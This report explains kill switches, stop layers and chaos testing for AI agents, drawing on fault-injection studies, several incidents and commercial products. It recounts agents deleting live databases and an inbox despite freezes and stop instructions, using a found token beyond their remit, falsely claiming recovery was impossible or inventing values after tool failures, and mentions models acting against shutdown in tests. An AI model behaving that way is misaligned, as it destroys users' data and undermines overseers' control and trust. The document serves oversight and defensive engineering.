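# Kill switches and chaos testing for AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run

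## Agents, stops and injected faults: the background

A kill switch lets an operator halt a machine or program from outside, without its cooperation. Chaos testing means causing a failure on purpose, under controlled conditions, to see how the rest of a system responds. Kill switches come from industrial machinery and chaos testing from large web services, and both now apply to AI agents. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, send emails or move money as well as write text. Operators need to be able to stop an agent that misbehaves, and to know beforehand what happens when part of the system breaks. Both are harder with agents than with ordinary software, because an agent can take different steps each time it is given the same task.

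### How an agent runs

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her £40 back. The agent has two parts, a language model that produces text and an ordinary program that carries out what the text requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle these two parts follow in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the refund agent would follow the same one.

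The program assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reply is either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as "look up order 4471". The program executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends it to the model again. Once the prompt includes the order, the model might request the refund policy, then a payment of £40 through the payment service, then an email to the customer. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool call. A run is one execution of this whole process, from the first instruction to the end.

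The model does not run between replies. The program sends it the full history every time, as GitHub's *The agent loop* explains for the company's own coding agent, so an operator who wants to halt the agent has to halt that program. A convenient place to do so is between a reply and the execution of its tool call. Anthropic's kit for building agents offers "hooks", pieces of the operator's own code that can block or alter a call before it goes out. Once the payment request has reached the payment service, the loop can no longer control it. The £40 transfer is an effect, a change in an outside system that remains after the agent stops.

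The agent workload also includes everything around the loop. Refund requests wait in a queue, and each one starts a new run. The agent may start sub-agents with loops of their own, such as one that examines photographs of damaged goods. It may have stored memory that a later run uses to continue the work. It holds credentials, such as the key that authorises payments. Other software may retry failed calls automatically. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) lists several such handlers, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times.

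Any of these can keep the work going after one loop has ended, and the details are easy to get wrong. Anthropic lets operators cap an agent's spending. The reply that reaches the cap still completes, then the software starts no new sub-agents and stops those still running in the background. Operators can also cap the number of passes through the loop, but in a session that accepts messages as they arrive, a message still in the queue at the limit starts a new turn and resets the count to zero. A session can also be saved and resumed on another machine with its full context, so killing the process on the first machine may only interrupt the work.

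### Four kinds of stop

A hard stop halts the agent at once, even if its current work is unfinished. If the shop kills the refund agent's process mid-run, the agent makes no further calls, but the customer may have her money and no email, or the shop's books may lack a payment that the bank has made. A graceful stop first brings the current work to a safe point. The agent completes the £40 refund, records it, sends the email and takes nothing more from the queue. A graceful stop is tidier, but it is the wrong choice if the agent has been paying the wrong people, because it allows one more wrong payment.

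Quarantine keeps the agent or its machine intact but cuts its access to everything else. The refund agent can no longer reach the payment service or the email server, but its memory and logs survive for whoever investigates. Revocation withdraws the agent's credentials, so the payment service refuses the key, even from a copy of the agent that the shop has forgotten about. Revocation does not undo payments the service has already accepted, and it also disables any other program that uses the same key. An operator may need more than one of these methods, and commercial products apply them at different layers of the system. *Game Days for Agents*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, raises a useful question about any of them: does the switch stop runs already under way, or only new ones?

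Machine builders have drawn similar distinctions for much longer. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the electrical equipment of machines (IEC, 2021), defines three stop categories. *Stop Categories*, a page from a Universal Robots manual, describes them in plain words. The right-hand column below applies them to the refund agent by analogy, since the standard covers machines and not software agents.

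| Category | On a machine | On the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power immediately | Kill the process and revoke the payment key at once, even in mid-refund |
| 1 | Stop under control, then remove power | Finish or cancel the current refund, record the outcome, then end the process and revoke the key |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep power on | Finish the current refund and start no other; the process, memory and key stay ready for use |

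ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes a category 1 stop in which the robot's motors brake the arm and the controller removes power after about one second. A refund has no such natural timescale, so the shop has to decide in advance what counts as a safe point and how long the operator should wait for the agent to reach one before killing it.

Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment, and must override every other function, according to a JVL motor manual. Category 2 does not qualify; *Stop Category*, from the equipment maker wenglor, reserves it for changes of operating mode. If the same rule applied to agents, a "pause" button that left an agent with a working payment key would not count as an emergency stop.

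The analogy is weakest at category 0, the hardest stop, which gives the shop less control than it gives a factory. Cutting the power takes away a motor's means of moving the machine. But the refund agent acts through other companies' computers, and the payment service will complete a transfer it has already accepted even if the shop shuts the agent down.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) centres on this spread of control. Perez sorts stopping problems into four types. The simplest is an escalator, followed by a process plant, which operators must shut down in sequence, and a railway, where halting one train affects others. The last is agentic AI, where many parties each control a part and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. He also argues that stopping is an institutional practice, of which the button is only one part. His example is an accident in February 2026,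 when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. The relevant measure is therefore the time to stop, which runs from the first harmful action to the last effect and includes the time people take to notice and decide. For the refund agent, noticing could easily take longer than the stop itself, because an overpaid customer has little reason to complain.

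### Where chaos testing came from

Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers in its live service. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company used it. The engineers measured normal operation by the number of videos that started per second, and they expected that number to stay the same when one server shut down. If it fell, they had found a weakness while watching for one.

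The method later became a short written text, *Principles of Chaos Engineering*. An online handbook page, *Chaos Engineering*, says that Netflix engineers published it in 2015, and the current version dates from March 2019. It sets out four steps and adds, among its further principles, a duty to keep the damage small. Applied to the refund agent, an experiment would go like this:

1. Measure normal operation. The shop counts the share of refund requests that end with the right customer receiving the right amount exactly once. Suppose it is 97%.
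2. State an expectation that the experiment could disprove, for instance that the share stays at 97% when the payment service is slow to answer.
3. Inject the fault. The shop puts a small program between the agent and the payment service and has it hold back some of the replies for an hour.
4. Limit the blast radius, which is everything that the experiment could affect. The shop uses a test account with no real money in it, or exposes only a few requests to the fault, and it decides beforehand what result will end the experiment early. These limits have to be in place before the fault is.
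5. Compare the requests that met the fault with those that did not. A clear difference disproves the expectation and tells the shop what to repair.

The fourth item has a precedent in the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a book chapter on the practice, points out that the disaster began with a resilience exercise, a test of a backup power source for the coolant pumps.

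Causing the fault is only the third step, which engineers call fault injection when it is done on its own. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main difference is that chaos engineering injects faults into the live system, whereas traditional fault injection usually takes place in a test environment. The *Principles of Chaos Engineering* also strongly recommends experimenting on live traffic, because a copy of a system never behaves quite like the original. This suits a video service, where a failed experiment means that some viewers have to press play again, but it is much less suitable for an agent that pays out money. For agents, the term "chaos testing" should therefore include experiments on a copy of the system, provided that they still have a stated expectation, a measure of normal operation and a limit on damage.

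A second difficulty is that the same fault may not produce the same failure twice. *Game Days for Agents* claims that classic chaos engineering assumes it will, and that agents break this assumption. The first claim goes too far, since the *Principles of Chaos Engineering* start from the observation that interactions between services cause unpredictable outcomes. But a server that loses its connection follows code written for that case, while an agent's next step comes from a new reply by the model.

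### Why the same fault has different results

Runs of the same task differ for several reasons. The most familiar is random sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software draws one, so a one-word difference early on can change the rest of the run. Even if the software always takes the most probable token, runs can still differ because the computers serving the model may add the same numbers in a different order from one request to the next, depending on what else they are processing. This causes tiny rounding differences that can tip a near-tie between two tokens. Woo and colleagues got identical output on every rerun by using an engine with a special exact mode. Tool results also vary as stock levels, order records and web pages change, and Bolin notes that some tool servers can even alter their list of tools in the middle of a conversation. The company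 that supplies the model may also update it without telling the shop, in which case last month's test was run on a different agent.

Suppose the refund agent has called for the £40 payment and gets no answer within thirty seconds. The program adds a timeout message to the history and queries the model again. Woo and colleagues call this point the decision step. The model can repeat the call, change it, call another tool or reply in text. They point out that a timeout does not establish that the action failed. The payment service may have sent the money, with only the confirmation lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists this case as "timeout-after-dispatch".

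In one run the model repeats the call. The customer gets her £40 if the first request never arrived, but £80 if it did, unless the shop attaches an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. In another run the model uses a different tool and issues £40 of store credit. The key doesn't prevent this, because the credit system has no access to the payment service's records, so the customer may end up with both. A better choice of tool would be a query asking the payment service whether the transfer went through, a check known as reconciliation. In a third run the model writes to the customer that her refund is on its way, although no tool has confirmed this. If the payment did fail, this is a silent failure, a wrong result that the system reports as success, and the shop will find out only when she complains.

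Experiments have produced all of these behaviours, but how often depends heavily on the set-up. Woo and colleagues gave six open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters tasks in which the correct response to a temporary error was to repeat the tool call. When the error appeared in the tool result, where agents normally find it, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Moving the same error and guidance elsewhere in the conversation changed what the models did.

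Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on 30 tasks in a sandbox with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. After a timeout, 60.0% of runs ended in a correct answer, sometimes after a retry or a switch to another tool. Another 25.3% ended in an honest report of failure or in no answer, and 14.7% ended in a wrong or unsupported value that the agent stated as fact. These shares pool four models and many tasks, so they do not show how one agent's results would vary over repeated runs of one task. Measuring that variation takes many runs and some statistics. The grading also covered only final answers, so it would not have caught a double payment. Across all nine faults, the rate of invented answers was 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

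In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found far less invention after a timeout than Kaynar and colleagues did. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance, forced it to call a tool, and made the tool return nothing usable. When the tool clearly reported a timeout, the model gave a dishonest answer (an invented value or a false excuse) in 0 to 1.2% of cases, depending on its instructions. The tasks probably explain much of the gap. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value that the model could get nowhere else, while Kaynar and colleagues' agents had several steps to complete and could build a wrong answer from other available data.

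In both studies, agents did worse when a failure looked like a success. When the tool reported "ok" but had blacked out the value, Gemini's rate of dishonest answers rose to 45.3% under a typical operator's instructions. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, incomplete results returned without an error led to invented answers in 38.3% of runs. A shop that tests its refund agent only with timeouts would miss this problem. It should also have the order system return two of a customer's three purchases, with no error message, and check what the agent refunds.

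## Deleted databases and inboxes: when the user cannot stop the agent in time

Unexpected tool results have also contributed to accidents outside the laboratory. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after some of its queries came back empty. In April 2026, another coding agent did the same after a credential did not match. In February 2026, an email agent reportedly kept deleting messages while its user told it to stop. All three agents had written instructions that should have prevented this, and none of the users could stop the agent before it did damage.

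### A code freeze made of words

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app on the site. According to SaaStr, the app's database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) described as a measure to prevent any change to live systems. He repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the whole database, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. No kill switch could have helped by then, because the deletion had finished before he knew about it.

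The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin got the data back, and in an 18 July post reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback restores.

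The agent's account of its own motives deserves the same caution. It wrote that it had "panicked", but a model asked to explain a mistake generates a plausible explanation the same way it generates any other text. An operator deciding how to recover lost data should check with the service that stores it rather than rely on the agent.

The set-up explains the deletion better than the agent's apology does. According to SaaStr, the preview and live versions of the app shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not expected, and Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze was only a request in the conversation, and the agent still had working access to the data.

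On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes, mainly separate development and production databases for each app. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database and the published app to the production one. The company also worked on easier rollbacks and on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss code but not change it. On 1 August Replit (2025) gave the agent access to the company's documentation, which should make false statements about recovery less likely. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases gives more protection, since an agent that ignores every instruction can then destroy only test data, unless it has another route to the live data.

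### An inbox that the user could not save from her phone

OpenClaw is an agent program that people install on their own computers and instruct by sending it messages. Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, ran it on a Mac mini. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox. She then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

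The agent started deleting without asking. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue posted on X on 23 February 2026, describing how she ran to the Mac mini as if she were defusing a bomb. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces the post, and Fortune (2026) quoted from it.

Yue suspected that the size of her main inbox caused the failure, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long session fills the window, the program replaces older parts of the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction. If the shorter version leaves out "don't action until I tell you to", the model no longer receives that instruction. The test inbox may have been too small to fill the window, in which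 case weeks of good behaviour there gave no evidence about this failure. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to be proactive. Yue had deleted those she found in the agent's files but was not sure she had found them all.

The evidence is thinner here than for Replit, because nearly all of it comes from Yue's own posts. TechBriefly put the loss at more than 200 emails, but her post of 23 February gives no number, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists the case only as a reported attempt to delete her emails despite stop commands. It is unclear how many emails she got back and what, if anything, OpenClaw's developers changed in response. The case is therefore better evidence about stopping an agent than about the damage the agent did.

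### Stopping by message and stopping by process

A typed "stop" can fail with any agent built on the loop described earlier, because the program only adds it to the next prompt. Models usually comply, but they may instead request another deletion. The message also doesn't affect tool calls that are already running, and some programs queue new messages until the current turn ends, by which time the agent may have finished deleting.

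Ending the process stops the agent whether or not the model would have complied, because once the operating system halts the program that runs the loop, nothing the model generates can lead to another tool call. A typed request to the model doesn't guarantee this, and neither did Lemkin's freeze, so neither counts as a kill switch.

A chat message can stop an agent without relying on the model if the developer has the program check each incoming message for an exact command, such as "/stop", and halt the loop before the model receives anything. The command looks like an ordinary message on the screen, and if a user types "please stop" instead, the program may pass her words to the model. She can find out whether the program handles a command itself by giving the agent a long, harmless task, sending the command and checking whether the tool calls stop.

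To stop an agent by ending its process, the user also needs access to that process. Yue couldn't end the program from her phone, so the agent could keep working until she reached the Mac mini. Several companies now sell remote switches for agents, which would save the user a trip to the computer, but the user would still need time to notice that something is wrong.

### How much damage a delay allows

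A simple estimate shows what a slow stop costs:

damage = rate of harmful actions × time to stop

Suppose an email agent deletes 2 emails a second. Its user takes 150 seconds to notice, spends 30 seconds typing instructions that have no effect, and needs another 60 seconds to reach the computer and end the process. (These figures are invented and do not describe Yue's case.) The time to stop is 240 seconds, and the agent deletes 2 × 240 = 480 emails. A switch on the user's phone that saved the last 60 seconds would spare 120 emails.

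A rate limit slows the deletions, so the agent does less damage before the user stops it. The user could route the agent's requests through a gateway, a server that allows only ten deletions a minute. Over the same four minutes, the agent could then delete only 40 emails. Without the limit, she would have to notice the deletions, decide to stop them and end the process within 20 seconds to keep the loss that low. But a legitimate clean-up of 480 emails would also take 48 minutes instead of four, which hardly matters for an inbox but could for a busy shop.

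The gateway should limit the number of emails deleted, not just the number of calls. If the mail service accepts a single call that deletes 50 emails, a limit of 10 calls a minute permits 500 deletions a minute, or 2,000 in four minutes, which is worse than the original agent with no limit. In a payment system, the gateway should count pounds as well as payments.

The calculation also assumes that the user notices a slower agent just as quickly, and she may not. Suppose she notices only after 100 emails are gone, then needs 90 seconds to stop the agent. Without a limit she loses 100 + 180 = 280 emails. With one she loses 100 + 15 = 115, a smaller reduction than before. At 2 deletions a second, the agent reaches the limit after five seconds. If the gateway alerts the user then, and she again needs 90 seconds to stop the agent, she loses only about 20 emails.

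### When one call is enough

The estimate works when the damage consists of many small actions. But a rate limit that permits any deletions lets the first one through, and that one may destroy everything.

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes what happened next, based on statements by PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, and by Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an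 access token (a kind of key) that it had found on the user's machine. The volume held both the production database and its backups. Crane said the deletion took about nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

Crane could not have changed this result by responding faster, because there would have been one harmful action whether he reacted after ten seconds or ten minutes. To prevent it by hand, somebody would have had to be watching a task they had no reason to watch, and to notice the request, understand it and cut it off within seconds.

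Information Age reported that Crane at first believed three months of bookings were gone, because the newest backup he could recover was three months old. Some rental companies had no record of customers who had come to collect their cars. But Railway also kept off-site copies in case of hardware failure, and its staff restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. By then Crane had already described 30 hours of disruption. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that some recent data could not be recovered, but Crane and Railway both said that they had it back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete.

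### Protection that does not depend on a fast stop

The agent could delete the volume because its token covered everything in the customer's account, as Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or to one environment within it, but the page for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious. If the agent's token had covered only the staging environment, Railway would have refused a request to delete a production volume. Operators should also search for keys on any machine where an agent runs, because an agent that can read files can use the keys it finds in them.

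Narrow permissions help less when the dangerous action is part of the job. An agent that tidies an inbox has to be able to delete emails, so the next protection is approval, where the program holds a tool call until a person accepts it. Yue had asked for this, but only in an instruction to the model. The program or a gateway has to enforce it by blocking the call until a person approves it.

After the deletion, Crane called for confirmations that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as typing the volume's name or approving the action by text message or email. But an agent that has the volume's name can type it, and an agent that manages the user's inbox could answer an email. A text message to a phone that the agent cannot reach is safer. A person who gets forty approval requests an hour may stop reading them, so approval is best kept for actions that are large or hard to undo.

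Railway's main remedy was to delay deletions requested by programs. Its dashboard already kept a deleted volume for 48 hours, but a program's request took effect at once. The company knew of this difference, because an employee explained it to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. On 1 May Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour period now covered requests from programs too, and according to Abdelwahab the company also delayed the deletion of backups. In a case like Crane's, the user would now have two days to stop the deletion instead of a few seconds. The delay protects the data only if the agent cannot use its own credentials to shorten it. An online shop could similarly hold its refund agent's larger payments for an hour.

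Backups are the last protection, and they have to be where the agent's credentials cannot reach them. PocketOS's own copies were on the volume that the agent deleted, but Railway's off-site copies were out of its reach. Even with well-placed backups, a company that copies its database every night can still lose almost a day of bookings. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026, and that the backups saved only part of the data.

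Restoring a backup can also lead the agent to repeat actions it has already taken on outside systems. Suppose the shop restores last night's database after its refund agent has issued refunds all morning. The bank has sent the money, but the restored records list those refunds as unpaid. Unless the shop first reconciles its records with the bank's, the agent will refund the same customers again on its next run.

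## Commercial kill switches: where a stop acts and what it leaves running

Yue could stop her email agent only at the computer where it ran, but a company that runs many agents can act at several layers. It can end an agent's process, block its requests to the model or to its tools, withdraw its credentials, cut its network connection or switch off its machine. Commercial kill switches act at one or more of these layers, and a stop at any of them leaves something running.

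Suppose the online shop notices at 2 p.m. that its refund agent is making two £40 payments a minute to customers who have returned nothing. One payment request has just gone out. A sub-agent is examining photographs of a broken lamp, forty refund requests are queued, and a supervisor program restarts the agent whenever it crashes.

### What each layer stops

Ending the agent's process halts the loop at once, but the sub-agent continues if it runs as a separate process. The supervisor program may also treat the missing process as a crash and start a new one, which takes the next refund from the queue. The shop should therefore stop the scheduler, the program that starts new runs, before it ends the process. The kill takes only a moment, but finding every process that belongs to the agent can take much longer, and a graceful stop also has to wait for the current refund.

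Sub-agents are the hardest to find. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026), that agents may start sub-agents or pass on tasks in ways that operators cannot always see. They recommend that operators keep a register of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. They also recommend that systems refuse access to any agent not on the register, and that an agent's permission to delegate work have an expiry date.

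The shop can also leave the process running and cut it off from the model. If all prompts pass through a model gateway, the gateway can refuse them, and without new replies there are no new tool calls. This also stops the sub-agent if its prompts use the same gateway and the block covers its identity. But one reply can contain several tool calls. If the last reply requested five payments, the program may still send all five and automatically retry any that fail, since neither step needs the model. The stop is delayed until the program has worked through that reply. The program might also treat the refusal as a temporary fault and keep trying, in which case the agent resumes mid-task when the shop lifts the block.

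A tool gateway sits between the agent's program and outside services. It can refuse payments and still allow order look-ups, so a shop can prevent further losses without stopping the agent. The block takes effect at the agent's next tool call. The model keeps running, receives the refusal as a tool result, and may issue store credit instead. The gateway has no control over tools that bypass it, such as commands the agent runs on its own machine.

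Cutting the network connection blocks all prompts, tool calls and emails that travel over it, whether or not they use a gateway. The agent's process can still change files on its own machine, and if the model runs there too, the whole loop continues. Outside services still carry out work the agent has already given them, such as sending an email scheduled for the evening. How soon the cut takes effect depends on how quickly the new rule reaches every firewall, and on whether it closes open connections or only refuses new ones. The shop should leave a route open for the agent's logs, or it won't be able to see what the agent does next.

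Switching off the machine stops everything on it, including sub-agents that nobody knew about and healthy agents that share the machine. It also erases anything held only in working memory, which investigators may need. Many cloud systems start a replacement on another machine within seconds or minutes, so the operator also has to disable automatic replacement. A separate processor that controls the machine's network traffic can instead quarantine the agent and leave its memory intact.

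Stopping the agent at any layer does not take back the payment request sent at 2 p.m., and the forty requests stay in the queue for whichever agent or employee takes over.

### How long a revoked credential keeps working

Withdrawing the agent's payment credential should stop its payments wherever the agent is running. How soon they stop depends on how the payment service checks credentials.

Many services accept an access token, a temporary credential with an expiry time. If the service checks every request with the token's issuer, revocation takes effect at the next payment. The service can instead check only the issuer's signature and the expiry time, which are both in the token. This is faster and needs no connection to the issuer, but the service will keep accepting payments until the token expires, even if the shop has revoked it.

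A token that is valid for 60 minutes can therefore keep working for up to 60 minutes after revocation, and one that is valid for 5 minutes for up to 5. At two £40 payments a minute, the difference is large:

| Token lifetime | Longest delay after revocation | Further payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 | £4,800 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 | £400 |

The actual delay is the time left on the token. If the agent obtained a 60-minute token at 1.45 p.m. and the shop revokes it at 2 p.m., the payments can continue until 2.45 p.m. If revocations come at random moments, the average delay is half the token's lifetime, which is 30 minutes for the 60-minute token and two and a half minutes for the five-minute one.

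The shop also has to stop renewals. Programs often obtain new access tokens automatically by presenting a second, longer-lived credential, so if the shop revokes only the current access token, the agent's program can request another. Short token lifetimes have drawbacks too. The program has to renew a 5-minute token twelve times as often as a 60-minute one, and if the server that issues 5-minute tokens fails for longer than five minutes, every agent that depends on it stops.

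Expiry does not help if a system checks the agent's permissions only at start-up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit the outdated approval. They recommend checking every request against a central set of rules and using credentials that expire when the job is complete.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, separately gave similar advice in August 2026. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that it recommends the shortest workable lifetime for credentials. It also describes a setup in which a proxy (a server that passes requests on) adds the credential to each request, so the agent never holds it. The shop can then block the agent's next payment by removing the payment credential from the proxy, even if the credential has not expired.

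Expiry is the only stop that doesn't require anyone to notice anything. A forgotten agent loses its access when its token runs out and nothing renews it. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommended time-limited credentials so that "the agents don't operate in perpetuity".

### Cutting the link to the model

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things their operators had not approved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It intends to replace the advice with formal guidance. Turner reports that the NCSC wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately at any time. Because stopping the process may not be enough, the NCSC says operators should also have controls that quickly restrict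 the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the servers that run its model.

Cutting an agent's link to the model is a useful way to stop it because every new tool call depends on a new reply from the model. If a copy of the refund agent is running on a machine that the shop has forgotten, the shop cannot end its process, but it can close its account with the model provider. That would stop the copy unless it has credentials for another provider. It would also stop every other agent that uses the account, so it is better to give each agent a separate identity, as the NCSC recommends, and block only the one that needs to stop.

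If the model runs on the shop's own servers, the shop would have to stop the agent by breaking the internal connection between the agent and the model server. Blocking internet access would change nothing under the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, which already allows no external connection and uses a locally hosted model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also advises operators to keep the agent, its supporting systems and the servers that run the model separate where possible, which makes that connection easier to break.

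The NCSC wants named people to be responsible for an agent's activity. It also suggests that operators first run experiments in office hours, when more staff can watch. They can extend the experiments to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Otherwise, an agent that fails outside office hours could run for hours before anyone stops it.

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls at several points in a task, including live monitoring, interruption while the agent is working and ways to reverse its actions afterwards. They also recommend chaos testing and practising incident response. But their main limit, which applies before any of these controls, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An agent that can pay out money without approval is hard to fit within that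 limit.

Some models have acted against shutdown in tests, so the switch must be out of the agent's reach. The refund agent should not have an account that can change the gateway's rules or restart the agent's process. The joint guidance also recommends that agents be unable to write to logs or change their own privileges.

### Three commercial products

Agent Kill Switch, from MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, acts mainly at the model gateway. The customer can block one request, one session, one agent instance (a single running copy) or a whole tenant (everything in one customer's part of the platform). MuleSoft says the usual alternative, shutting down the whole environment in which the agent runs, takes several minutes and also stops the healthy agents there.

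A hard stop blocks the agent at all of the customer's model proxies at once, so it cannot reach the model through another one. Other agents on the network also refuse its requests. MuleSoft claims this makes automatic retries ineffective. That is plausible for requests to the model, but the company does not describe a block on payments that the agent's program sends directly to an outside service. The shop would still need to check for tool calls left over from the model's last reply.

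MuleSoft also claims that a single "Restore" command returns the agent to the exact state it was in before the stop, without anyone repairing data by hand. Even if it does, an employee may have paid waiting customers manually during the stop, so the shop should reconcile its records first, as it would after restoring a backup.

Each stop also leaves a record of who ordered it, when, how broad it was and what it affected. Every entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if anyone later alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. MuleSoft advises customers to practise a stop and a restore on an agent that is not in live use. Operators can also rehearse this with open-source software such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit.

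The security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced its AI Kill Switch at its European conference. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* gives the date as 3 November. The switch is part of Falcon Guardian, which finds and monitors a company's agents. An authorised administrator can stop an agent, keep it from restarting on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut its access to the company's network. The software records each action.

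In its list of functions, CrowdStrike says the stop works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint" (the computer that runs the agent), although it advertises that the switch terminates an agent "at its root, where it runs". DQ Channels also describes termination on the endpoint as the next step. So at launch, a stopped agent's process might keep running on its machine without access to whatever the gateway controls.

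SiliconANGLE reported in September that CrowdStrike's AI Gateway was still in pre-beta, an early stage of testing. CrowdStrike plans to have it apply the customer's rules to every call, including calls to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside software. If the kill switch uses this gateway, as its description suggests, it can act on both the agent's calls to its model and its calls to tools. The relaunch block is narrower and does not cover a copy of the agent on a machine outside the chosen group. The network cut does not stop a copy on another company's servers that holds a valid payment key.

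NVIDIA announced two components in September 2026. One of them, OpenShell, is open-source software that runs each agent in an isolated environment and controls its access to files, networks, tools, processes and credentials. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, OpenShell permits nothing by default, and the operator grants access through written rules. OpenShell enforces these rules outside the agent, so a prompt cannot switch them off.

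Sentry is a second layer of control that runs on a BlueField-4, a processor that handles network traffic separately from the machine's main processor. In one of NVIDIA's data-centre designs, the BlueField-4 sits between the agent and its model, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), so Sentry can inspect the agent's requests and the replies. It can also quarantine an agent that tries to cross the boundary set by the software. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") says Sentry is meant to keep working even if an attacker or an agent gains control of the main system. But Sentry requires supported hardware, so a shop that rents ordinary cloud servers could use OpenShell but might not have access to Sentry.

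The table places the announced functions on the layers described above. A dash means that the maker announced no specific function there.

| Layer | MuleSoft | CrowdStrike | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process or scheduler | – | Blocks relaunch on chosen machines; termination on the machine planned | OpenShell isolates the agent and controls its processes |
| Model gateway | Blocks the agent at every model proxy | Stops the agent at the gateway | Sentry inspects and can interrupt traffic with the model |
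| Tool gateway | Other agents refuse its requests | Planned gateway rules cover tool calls | Both components apply rules for access to tools |
| Credentials | – | – | OpenShell controls which credentials the agent can use |
| Network | – | Cuts access to the company network | OpenShell limits connections |
| Host or hardware | – | – | Sentry acts from a separate processor |

Other companies fill some of the gaps. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists competing products, including a switch from Straiker that can withdraw an agent's access to particular tools and data.

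### What the speed claims measure

NVIDIA (2026) claims that Sentry contains threats "in milliseconds". MuleSoft claims that a mistaken stop causes only a few seconds of downtime. CrowdStrike's announcement gives no time. Neither the companies' descriptions nor the coverage by Help Net Security, TechRadar and Cybernews includes an independent test of any of the three products, so a buyer would have to measure the speeds in its own systems.

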